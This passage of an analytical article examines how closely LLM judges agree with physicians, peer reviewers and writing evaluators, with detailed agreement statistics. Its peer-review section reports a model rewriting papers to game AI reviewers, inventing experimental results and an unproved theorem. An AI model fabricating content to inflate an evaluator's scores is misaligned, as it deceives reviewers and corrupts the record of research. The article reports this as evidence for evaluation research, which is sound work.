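The 0.96 comes from a panel of four models scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, and the 0.66 from GPT-5.2 sorting links between medical terms into four categories. The two tasks have different numbers of labels, and so different levels of chance agreement. A median of such figures reflects the mix of studies that people happened to publish, so it doesn't show that model judges are right about 83% of the time.

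Selective reporting probably also inflates the figures. Researchers usually validate a judge because they want to use it. If agreement is poor, they can rewrite the prompt, switch models or omit the result, and readers see only the final version. At most 36 of the 134 studies contributed to the review's summaries of agreement, kappa and correlation. Some of the others validated their judges with different statistics, but we can't assume that the rest would have shown equally good agreement.

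The ranges also leave out some bad results from the studies they cover. In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues describe one judge whose agreement fell to 0.51 and another whose kappa fell to 0.24, both well below the published ranges.

### At least one expert, or most of them

The judge that scored 0.51 agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%. Both figures come from the same verdicts, and they differ because on 32% of items the judge matched at least one expert but not a majority.

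Matching at least one expert is easier because any disagreement among the experts helps the judge. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge can't fail on an item that splits the panel, since there is an expert on each side. If the experts are unanimous on a share $u$ of items, and the judge matches them on a share $a$ of those, its agreement with at least one expert is

$$A_{any} = 1 - u(1-a)$$

A coin toss has an $a$ of 0.5. If the experts were unanimous on only 34% of items, a coin toss would match at least one of them 83% of the time and the majority 50% of the time, almost exactly the published figures. The real judge may have done better than a coin toss, particularly if it had more than two labels to choose from, but the 0.83 is not evidence that it did. Adding experts to the panel can raise $A_{any}$ but never lower it, however bad the judge is. Interpreting the 0.83 requires knowing how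 often a held-out expert matches at least one of the others.

Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts in a study of simulated patients. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 after the researchers altered them. Kappa can fall because one label has become rarer, so the drop may exaggerate how much worse the judge became. Even so, testing it only on ordinary material would not have revealed the drop, and a health judge is most needed for unusual material.

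### HealthBench: one criterion at a time

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, evaluates health advice against many specific criteria. Each test case is a conversation that ends with a user's message, and physicians wrote a rubric for each one. A response gains points for each criterion it meets, or loses them if the criterion describes an error. A model grader decides which criteria the response meets, and the score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

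To test the grader, physicians gave their own verdicts on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed these 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged the same criterion for the same response. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

HealthBench reports agreement as macro F1. The F1 score for one label combines precision (the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician shares) with recall (the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader finds). It turns out to be the same quantity as the agreement on passes, $p_{pos}$, from the first section. Macro F1 is the plain average over both labels:

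$$F1_{macro} = \frac{p_{pos} + p_{neg}}{2}$$

Macro F1 gives equal weight to the F1 scores for the two labels. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese-language health benchmark, points out that this makes it less sensitive than raw agreement to one label being much more common. If the two raters pass the same share of items, macro F1 equals $(1+\kappa)/2$, where $\kappa$ is Cohen's kappa. Guessing then scores about 0.5, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.4.

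HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' judgments. The physicians' pass rate and disagreement rate imply a macro F1 of about 0.68 between two physicians, so the grader matched a physician about as well as another physician would. Two groups have since repeated the comparison with other graders. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench cases for Japan and also tested graders on overlapping English cases.

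| Test | Model grader, macro F1 | Two physicians, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | about 0.68 (calculated) |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Hisada and colleagues, English cases | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |

The grader is slightly ahead in two rows and behind in the third. The differences are small enough to depend on which cases the researchers chose, and agreement is not high in any row. Two Japanese physicians who graded responses to the adapted cases agreed slightly more, giving the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria (kappa 0.51).

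Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and that dropping the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing or ambiguous information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas treat most of the remaining variation, 81.8% of the total, as disagreement specific to the case. This overstates the disagreement because their statistical model has no term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad responses.

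In the hard cases described in *ClinConsensus*, a plausible response often leaves something important implicit, such as a limit on a medication or when the patient should seek emergency care. Physicians disagree about whether it needs to be spelled out. GPT-5 seems to require more explicit statements than physicians do, based on results from *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations with images. Its agreement with physicians, measured by Gwet's AC1, was lower on criteria that add points (0.77) than on those that deduct them (0.92), because the physicians awarded points more readily. The 0.92 may overstate agreement, since AC1 stays high when both raters rarely find an error.

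Grading by criterion seems to match physicians' scores more closely than asking for one overall score. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a rubric-based grader's case scores correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary model judge. The published p-values imply only about 50 cases, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The rubric itself can also be wrong for the patient. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted criteria with a plain machine translation, which could still require a foreign emergency number or penalise correct information about a Japanese cough syrup. Among the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of the grader's verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when it repeated the grading. Yet the two versions produced similar rankings of 18 models (Kendall's tau 0.82), so a developer looking only at the ranking would have had little reason to suspect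 that the translated rubric was penalising good advice for patients in Japan.

OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional uses conversations with clinicians. According to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), the benchmark's recommended grader is GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. A newer grader may apply a rubric more accurately, but it can't deduct points for an error that no criterion covers.

### Dietitians, psychologists and the expert persona

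Before HealthBench, people who doubted model judges in health usually cited a small study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. Ten lay people per field also chose between the answers, as did GPT-4, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an expert persona, which told it to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist.

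| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts, ordinary prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and experts, expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people, ordinary prompt | 80% | 80% |
| Judge and lay people, expert persona | 76% | 76% |

The study's abstract gives only the persona figures, so people often quote 68% and 64% as if they were the ordinary result.

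All the judge's percentages are multiples of four, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. In that case, the persona raised the judge's agreement with the experts by one question in each field and lowered its agreement with the lay people by one. A difference of one question is far too small to show that personas work. On narrower criteria, the effect went both ways. Agreement with dietitians on accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, but agreement with psychologists on clarity fell from 70% to 40%. Each of these figures is based on only about ten questions.

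The gap between the judge and the experts is probably larger than the table shows. If the judge was compared with the experts' majority choice, it had the same advantage as GPT-4 in the commit-message study. Two experts who agree 75% of the time on a choice between two answers must each side with the prevailing view about 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. The fair comparison would then be 64% for the judge and about 85% for a dietitian.

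In the written explanations, GPT-4 tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the experts wanted short answers that a worried client could take in. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed problems of this kind. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. That is plausible, though with 25 questions per field the difference is only four or five questions. They report a p-value of less than 0.0001, but they presumably counted every person's vote as independent evidence.

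Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested the same kind of choice on a much larger scale. Their data come from a platform where clinicians write short patient cases, some containing deliberate traps, and compare two models' answers. Two hundred clinicians took part, and at least two reviewed each of 1,325 pairs of answers. Gemma-4-31B then judged the same pairs.

On the 576 pairs where the clinicians were unanimous, the judge's kappa was 0.58 with ties included and 0.72 without. On all 1,325 pairs, its kappa with the most common clinician verdict was 0.36, while a held-out clinician compared with the same colleagues had a kappa of 0.31. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as well as one more clinician would, and possibly a little better. It's hard to call either result a success, because two clinicians looking at the same pair had a kappa of only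 0.22.

The results are less encouraging when the judge compares answers on a particular criterion. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe the judge's kappa of 0.31 on safety as close to the 0.31 between clinicians. But the judge's figure covers only pairs on which the clinicians agreed about safety, while the clinicians' figure also includes pairs on which they disagreed. The next table compares both with individual clinicians' reviews of the 576 pairs.

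| Criterion | Judge and one clinician, kappa | Two clinicians, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Fit with the clinical setting | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Appropriate confidence | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The judge trails the clinicians most on fit with the setting and on safety. It is close to them on the other three criteria, including clarity, which GPT-4 had trouble with in 2024.

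OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, matched the unanimous verdicts less often than any of the open models tested. It matched them on 65.5% of pairs, compared with 76.4% for the much smaller Gemma model and at least 66% for every other open model. All the judges ran without extended reasoning, which may have held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The prompt also gave every judge an expert persona, beginning by calling it an expert medical clinician. The published checks vary the answer order, the treatment of ties and the way of reading off the verdict, but they all keep the persona, so the larger study can't show whether it helps. The case for expert personas in health still rests on one question out of 25.

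### Panels of models that agree with each other

When clinicians are too expensive, researchers often have several models judge the answers and treat agreement among them as a sign of quality. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on answers to community-health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They used 40 judges: 14 base models and 26 adapted versions. When choosing the better of two answers, the base models had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other but only 0.128 with people.

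The ratings came from 15 annotators, whom the study doesn't describe as clinicians. The dataset pools their ratings without recording who gave each one, so there is no human baseline for the 0.128.

A second dataset fills this gap. It contains 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. Ratings of whether the language was acceptable had an average correlation of 0.36 between two of the five model judges, 0.36 between two people, and 0.21 between a model and a person. The models agreed with each other as much as the people did, but they were partly judging something different. In the community-health examples, the models gave weight to medical completeness, while people cared more about whether care was affordable and the answer was reassuring. GPT-4 and the psychologists disagreed over detail in a similar way.

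Averaging several judges cancels their individual errors but keeps the preferences they share. The formula used earlier for the commit-message raters needs one change here, because a judge's correlation with the human reference ($r_1$) can differ from its correlation with another judge ($r_{JJ}$). The average of $k$ judges then has a correlation with the human reference of

$$r_k = \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{r_{JJ} + (1 - r_{JJ})/k}}$$

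As $k$ grows, this approaches $r_1/\sqrt{r_{JJ}}$. For a given $r_1$, this limit is lower when the judges agree more with each other.

Mukherjee and colleagues held out each of the three people in turn and compared that person's scores, and the judges' scores, with the average of the other two people's scores. They report the results as angles between sets of scores, and the cosine of each angle is a correlation. The last column below is an estimate from the formula, using the correlations between people.

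| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One person | Five people (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Two model judges were enough to beat one person on task quality, which depends on constraints that a rater can check. Even five fell short on language and hallucinations. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no number of similar judges would catch up with one person on those two criteria. That seems too pessimistic, because they assume that the gains shrink faster than the formula implies. Under the formula, an unlimited panel would reach 0.42 for language and 0.49 for hallucinations, about level with a single person. But a panel of models usually replaces a panel of people, and five people would do far better.

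The healthcare studies give mixed support for using panels of models as judges. Li and colleagues note that panels cluster near the top of the agreement range, with two at 0.90 and 0.96, but those panels had different tasks from the single judges with lower agreement. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested a panel and its members on the same pairs. The majority vote of the panel's three models had a kappa of 0.56 with the unanimous clinicians, slightly below its best member's 0.58.

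Agreement among models isn't always misleading. In *MedRealMM*, three model judges agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other, perhaps because a detailed rubric left less room for preferences the models share. But the researchers had to ask physicians to find that out. A developer would learn more about a panel by comparing its judgments with physicians' on a few hundred items than by adding ten more models.

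## Research papers scored by peer reviewers

Peer reviewers are an even noisier reference than clinicians. At ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, two reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only about 0.18. No model judge, however good, can closely match scores this noisy, so a correlation of 0.5 can be a strong result. In the 2026 studies, the better models rank papers at least as well as an additional reviewer would. But most models score too high, and they agree with each other on things that reviewers don't see.

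### How much reviewers disagree

Most of this research uses ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) because it publishes its reviews. A paper usually gets about four reviewers, who each write a review and give a score on an even-numbered scale up to 10. A 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold, and a 6 means marginally above it. Senior committee members then decide whether to accept the paper.

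*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.180 between reviewers' scores for the same paper, across all 19,490 papers, using scores given before authors replied to the reviews. *DeepInstructor* (Pei, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for evaluating research ideas, reports the same Pearson correlation from nearly the same data, and a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.176.

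A detection tool labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Judging by the number of pairs behind it, the 0.180 figure includes those reviews. It's unclear whether they raised or lowered it.

Two reviewers of the same ICLR paper gave the same score 34% of the time and were within two points of each other 80% of the time. Pei and colleagues argue from this that correlation makes reviewers look worse than they are. But ICLR scores are bunched together, so much of this agreement would happen by chance. A normal distribution that reproduces both percentages implies that reviews of two different papers would match about 30% of the time and be within two points about 76% of the time. Reading the same paper therefore adds only about four percentage points to either figure. In just over half of the papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least four points apart.

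### What the noise permits

The model behind the intraclass correlation works here too. Each score is the paper's consensus, meaning the average it would get from a very large pool of reviewers, plus the individual reviewer's departure from it. If these two parts have variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between two reviewers is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

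An $r$ of 0.18 means that only 18% of the variation in single scores reflects the consensus. Averaging $k$ scores divides the error variance by $k$. The share of the variation in the average that reflects the consensus is called its reliability, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives it in terms of $r$:

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}, \qquad R_4 = \frac{4 \times 0.18}{1 + 3 \times 0.18} \approx 0.47$$

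More than half of the variation in a four-reviewer average is therefore still noise. A judge that knew the consensus exactly would correlate with that average at $\sqrt{R_k}$, or 0.68. A single reviewer correlates with the consensus at $\sqrt{r}$, or 0.42, so a fifth reviewer would correlate with the average of the other four at 0.42 × 0.68 ≈ 0.29. The formula for held-out commit-message raters gives the same answer.

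| Expected correlation | With one reviewer | With the mean of four |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect predictor of the consensus | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| One further reviewer | 0.18 | 0.29 |

This assumes that reviewers err independently of each other and of the judge, and by similar amounts on every paper. If reviewers share a prejudice, such as a dislike of negative results, the formula counts it as part of the consensus, and a judge that shares it scores higher. In a small sample, a judge can also exceed 0.68 by luck.

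The figures also depend on which papers a study uses. If the papers differ more in quality but reviewer noise stays the same, $\sigma_t^2$ is larger and every correlation goes up. A study that deliberately includes many excellent and terrible papers will make its judges look better than one that picks papers at random.

### How the judges compare

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) used 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers in the versions that reviewers originally saw. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 and a Spearman's rho of 0.60 with the average human score, close to the 0.68 ceiling. Two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, had rank correlations of −0.02 and 0.09. They gave nearly every paper about the same score, averaging 7.9, while reviewers averaged 4.3.

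This random sample was slightly more varied than the conference as a whole. Single scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, and the published figures for accepted and rejected papers imply a standard deviation of about 1.25 for the paper averages. These figures suggest that reviewers' scores correlated with each other at about 0.23, which raises the ceiling to 0.73 and the figure for one further reviewer to 0.35. GPT-5 still does well, although with 50 papers the 95% confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.4 to nearly 0.8.

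The 120 papers in Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, are much more varied. The sample has 20 papers from each of six bands of average human rating, from below 3 to above 7, so the best and worst papers are heavily over-represented. Five models had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 with the average human score. The bands imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 for the paper averages, about 1.4 times what a random sample would have. If $u$ is that ratio, the usual correction for a change in spread is

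$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

This correction raises the ceiling from 0.68 to about 0.80, and the figure for one further reviewer from 0.29 to about 0.39. The weakest results in the study are therefore about as good as one more reviewer, and the strongest are clearly better. The best judge would have seemed almost perfect if compared with the uncorrected ceiling of 0.68.

Baumann and colleagues compared two models' scores with those of individual reviewers, rather than with averages, on 60 randomly chosen papers. The correlation with a reviewer was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while reviewers of the same 60 papers correlated with each other at 0.14. GPT-5.1 therefore agreed with a typical reviewer better than another reviewer did. The paper describes the models' agreement with people as weak, which is true in absolute terms.

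| Papers and reference | Judge | Judge's correlation | One further reviewer | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fichtl and colleagues: 50 at random, average score | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues: 120 from six rating bands, average score | Five models | 0.40 to 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Baumann and colleagues: 60 at random, single reviewers | GPT-5.1 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
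| The same 60 papers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The last two columns are estimates from the formulas above, using the conference-wide 0.18 for the 60-paper study.

Sampling probably also explains some of the differences between conferences in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). The company Sakana AI tested its own reviewing system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, on about 100 papers from each of three conferences, half accepted and half rejected. GPT-4.1 read each review and estimated a score from it. The rank correlation between these estimates and human scores was 0.57 for ICLR 2025, 0.39 for NeurIPS 2024 and 0.33 for ICML 2025. ICLR publishes all its rejected papers, but the other two publish one only if its authors agree, and authors are presumably more willing when the paper came close to acceptance. The NeurIPS and ICML samples would therefore vary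 less in quality, so their lower correlations don't show that the system is worse at judging papers from those conferences.

Data leakage is another possible problem. ICLR published the 2026 reviews in November 2025. The two judges with the highest correlations in the 120-paper study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, have training data that reportedly extend to December 2025 and January 2026, so they may have seen some of the reviews they were supposed to predict. GPT-5 can't have had this advantage in the 50-paper study, because the version tested dates from August 2025 and had no web access.

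### A stricter prompt

Li and colleagues had every model score the 120 original papers twice, once with a standard prompt and once with a strict one. Both prompts used the same form and rating scale. In the standard prompt, they asked for a critical evaluation and described what each score means. In the strict prompt, they told the model to start from 3, a reject, and to go higher only on concrete evidence. They also set upper limits on scores. For example, a paper whose main claims lacked adequate support could get at most 3, and one with several moderate weaknesses should usually get no more than 5. They told the model to choose the lower score when unsure between two.

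| Judge | Mean rating, standard | Mean rating, strict | Spearman's rho, standard | Spearman's rho, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | 6.46 | 0.448 | 0.464 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | 4.80 | 0.439 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | 4.27 | 0.401 | 0.395 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | 4.64 | 0.532 | 0.621 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | 4.44 | 0.497 | 0.565 |
| Human reviewers | 4.78 | 4.78 | – | – |

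The strict prompt lowered every model's average score by 0.7 to 2.1 points but changed the rankings much less. Gemini's average fell by 1.3 points, while its rank correlation rose by only 0.016, and two of the other models ranked the papers slightly worse. The rank correlations for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 rose by 0.09 and 0.07. That may be a real gain for the more capable models, but with 120 papers, differences of this size could be partly chance.

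Under the standard prompt, Gemini's average error was 2.93 points, and its average score was also 2.93 points above the reviewers'. These figures can match only if Gemini never scored a paper below the reviewers' average for that paper. Its mean score was 7.72 on a scale that allowed only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, which suggests that it gave most papers an 8. The strict prompt gave Gemini more room to separate good papers from bad ones, but Gemini hardly did so.

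With the strict prompt, Qwen's mean rating was 4.80, almost identical to the human mean of 4.78, but its ratings of individual papers were off by an average of 1.28 points. That is only slightly better than the average error of roughly 1.4 or 1.5 points that would result from giving all 120 papers a 4.8.

The human average also needs adjusting, because the judges and the reviewers used different scales. Both prompts used 5 for a paper marginally below the acceptance threshold and 3 for a reject, whereas ICLR's reviewers used 4 and 2. A judge that agreed with a reviewer that a paper fell below the threshold would therefore score it one point higher. If about half of the human scores were 4 or lower, which is likely with an average of 4.78, the equivalent human average on the judges' scale is about 5.3. Compared with that average, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about right with the standard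 prompt and too harsh with the strict one. Gemini was too generous with both.

Telling models in general terms to be tough may not be enough to bring their scores down to reviewers' levels. Baumann and colleagues told their models to keep "incredibly high standards", but GPT-5.1's scores still averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 6.1, compared with 4.3 for reviewers. The strict prompt's fixed starting point and upper limits seem more likely to have lowered the scores, but that prompt changed so many things at once that we can't tell from the comparison which ones mattered.

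### Two models that agree with each other

On the 60 papers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49 with each other, far more strongly than either did with people. Baumann and colleagues call such excessive agreement a "hivemind effect". Two excellent judges would also agree closely, so high agreement isn't a fault in itself.

Most of the 0.49 correlation between the two models must come from something that reviewers don't share. Dividing each model's correlation with a single reviewer by that reviewer's correlation with the consensus (0.42) gives an estimate of the model's correlation with the consensus, which is 0.61 for GPT-5.1 and 0.28 for Claude. If the models had in common only what reviewers also recognise, they would correlate with each other at about 0.61 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17. The rest of their agreement could come from a common bias, such as a preference for polished writing,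 or from a real merit that tired reviewers overlook, but the correlations alone can't distinguish the two.

Either way, it limits what a conference would gain by adding more models. The next table gives estimates of how well an average of several reviews would track the reviewers' consensus. They use the formula for panels of judges from the section on health advice, and assume that any two models correlate at 0.49 and that each tracks the consensus as well as these two do on average.

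| Reviews averaged | Human reviewers | Model reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

One model is about as good as one person, but adding more models stops helping much sooner than adding more people. These are rough estimates from only 60 papers. If the reviewer correlation is 0.14, as in this sample, instead of 0.18, four models would be about as good as four people, though a tenth model would still add much less than a tenth person.

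The models' written reviews were also more alike than people's. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then measured how similar those lists were. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81 when people wrote them and 0.88 when the models did. Some stock phrases recurred often, such as "How does the method handle", which appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers. Both models had the same prompt, which probably made their reviews more alike than they would be in practice.

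### Whether matching reviewers is the right goal

If two reviewers barely agree, their scores may not be worth imitating. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge serious faults in human review, citing NeurIPS experiments in which about half of the accepted papers would have had a different outcome with different reviewers. A follow-up to one of these experiments found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their later citation counts. A judge with a perfect 0.68 would have learned what reviewers tend to like, which is not necessarily the same as what makes good science.

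Teo and colleagues propose testing AI reviewers on whether they find errors. They took 257 published papers and used a model to map how each paper's claims depend on one another. They altered one claim at a time so that it contradicted the rest of the paper, which produced 1,164 faulty versions. When their system wrote four reviews of a version, at least one review caught the contradiction in more than 70% of the cases where it affected a main claim. The next best system, which used an OpenAI model, caught about a quarter as many. Giving one of the older systems the Claude model that Teo and colleagues used closed part of the gap.

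Unlike review scores, this kind of test has a right answer. But the same system did far worse on real mistakes. On papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, mostly in mathematics and physics, it identified the same error in 16% of cases and raised a similar concern in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, so newer ones may well find more. A conference would also need to know how many false alarms to expect, which planting errors doesn't measure. When researchers tried the system on their own manuscripts, they agreed with 68% of the weaknesses they rated. Authors aren't neutral about criticism of their own work, but some of the remaining 32% must have been false alarms.

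The best practical argument for AI reviews is that they can identify many weaknesses cheaply, at a time when submissions are growing faster than the supply of reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues pooled the weaknesses that people had identified in each ICLR paper. GPT-5's reviews mentioned 52% of them, while a held-out human review mentioned 27% of those found by the others. GPT-5's reviews were also far longer, with a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in the human reviews. When the comparison accounted for length, GPT-5 did only about as well as a person. It was better at catching important weaknesses, mentioning 46% of those rated essential and 12% of the minor ones. Someone still has to check the points that GPT-5 raised and no human reviewer did.

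AAAI, another large AI conference, added a clearly labelled AI review to every main-track paper in 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, participants preferred the AI reviews to human reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors.

Part of the case against letting models decide is that they share opinions, which don't cancel out across a panel as people's separate biases partly do. Baumann and colleagues also compared how well scores from human-written and AI-generated reviews predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, was 0.82 for the human scores and 0.71 for the AI ones. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random,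 a typical paper in the comparison had two or three human reviews and only one or two AI ones, so the human averages were less noisy. The committee also used these scores to make its decisions.

The more serious worry is that authors could game AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite each of the 60 papers in response to an AI review, without any new experiments, for about 25 US cents a paper. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average. Some of the increase could reflect clearer writing, and no panel of people re-scored the papers to find out. But a close reading of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point found invented material, including accuracy figures for an experiment that never took place and a new theorem without a proof. A dishonest author could also fool human reviewers this way, but with an AI reviewer, the author can test each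 version in advance and submit the one that scores best.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's models shouldn't write reviews, and that even with a diverse and robust system, the research community would need to settle who is accountable for its mistakes. Fichtl and colleagues would allow a narrower role, in which reviewers read the AI's comments only after forming their own opinion. That role seems to fit the evidence so far better, because it uses the models' coverage, leaves the score with people, and makes it less likely that four reviewers will all repeat the same model's opinion.

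## Fiction and other creative writing judged by professional writers

A peer reviewer can catch a wrong proof or a missing experiment, but two short stories can both be grammatical, complete and faithful to the brief, and a reader still has to choose between them. On pairs like that, model judges have on average agreed with trained evaluators only slightly more often than chance, though some judges have done much better. Professional writers and ordinary readers also disagree about what good writing is.

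### Taking away the easy cues

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 English, 600 Chinese) ranging from poems and fantasy stories to advertisements and eulogies. Twenty models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the brief. Eleven evaluators from an annotation service trained for eight hours, then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant good enough to publish. They had to show that they could critique creative writing, but they weren't necessarily published writers. The set includes pairs for which at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths weren't very different.

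The filter matters because a judge can do well on ordinary pairs without any taste. Suppose 60% of pairs contain one text with an obvious mistake, and people always prefer the other text. A judge that spots mistakes and otherwise guesses would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Without those pairs, it would score 50%.

Fourteen models, asked to choose between paired texts on creativity, style and emotional resonance, agreed with the evaluators 53.9% of the time on average. *Beyond Correctness* calls this indistinguishable from chance, but the best models clearly beat chance. Guessing on 1,200 English pairs would nearly always score within three points of 50%, whereas Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude Opus 4 61.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, significantly worse than guessing. Unless unusable replies counted as errors, o3 had a consistent preference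 that the evaluators didn't share.

The judges also did worse than seven reward models, which are trained on people's preferences and averaged 58.2%. Nearly all of the difference comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other six averaged about 54.5%, much like the judges, so the result is weak evidence that training works better than prompting. *Beyond Correctness* attributes the top model's scores to the reasoning it writes out before it decides. That explanation is doubtful, because a related model of the same size that also reasons first scored only 56.8% in English, and judges with extended reasoning did no better than those without.

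Accuracy varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poems and 35% on English scripts, though the percentages suggest there were only about 25 pairs of each. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the scripts, so they seem to have shared preferences that the evaluators didn't have.

The pairs have weaknesses too. When three people choose between two texts and nobody declares a tie, at least two must agree, so the agreement rule excludes few disputed pairs. The texts were also only loosely matched for length. In English, the standard deviation of length was about three times as large for the preferred texts as for the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the pairs were closely matched. And the benchmark compares judges with perfect agreement, not with a held-out evaluator, who would surely miss some pairs as well.

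### Newer judges on the same kind of pair

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included 263 of these pairs in a larger test called LongJudgeBench. Eight judges evaluated every pair in both orders, once with a plain prompt and once with a rubric.

As in the 2026 JudgeBench scores, a flip earns half a point. If $A$ is a judge's accuracy and $f$ its flip rate, its accuracy on the remaining pairs is

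$$A_{stable} = \frac{A - f/2}{1 - f}$$

The last column of the table uses this formula, assuming that the judges declared no ties.

| Judge | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, rubric | Verdict changes with order | Accuracy on stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% | 61% |
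| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 50.8% | 78.7% | 55% |

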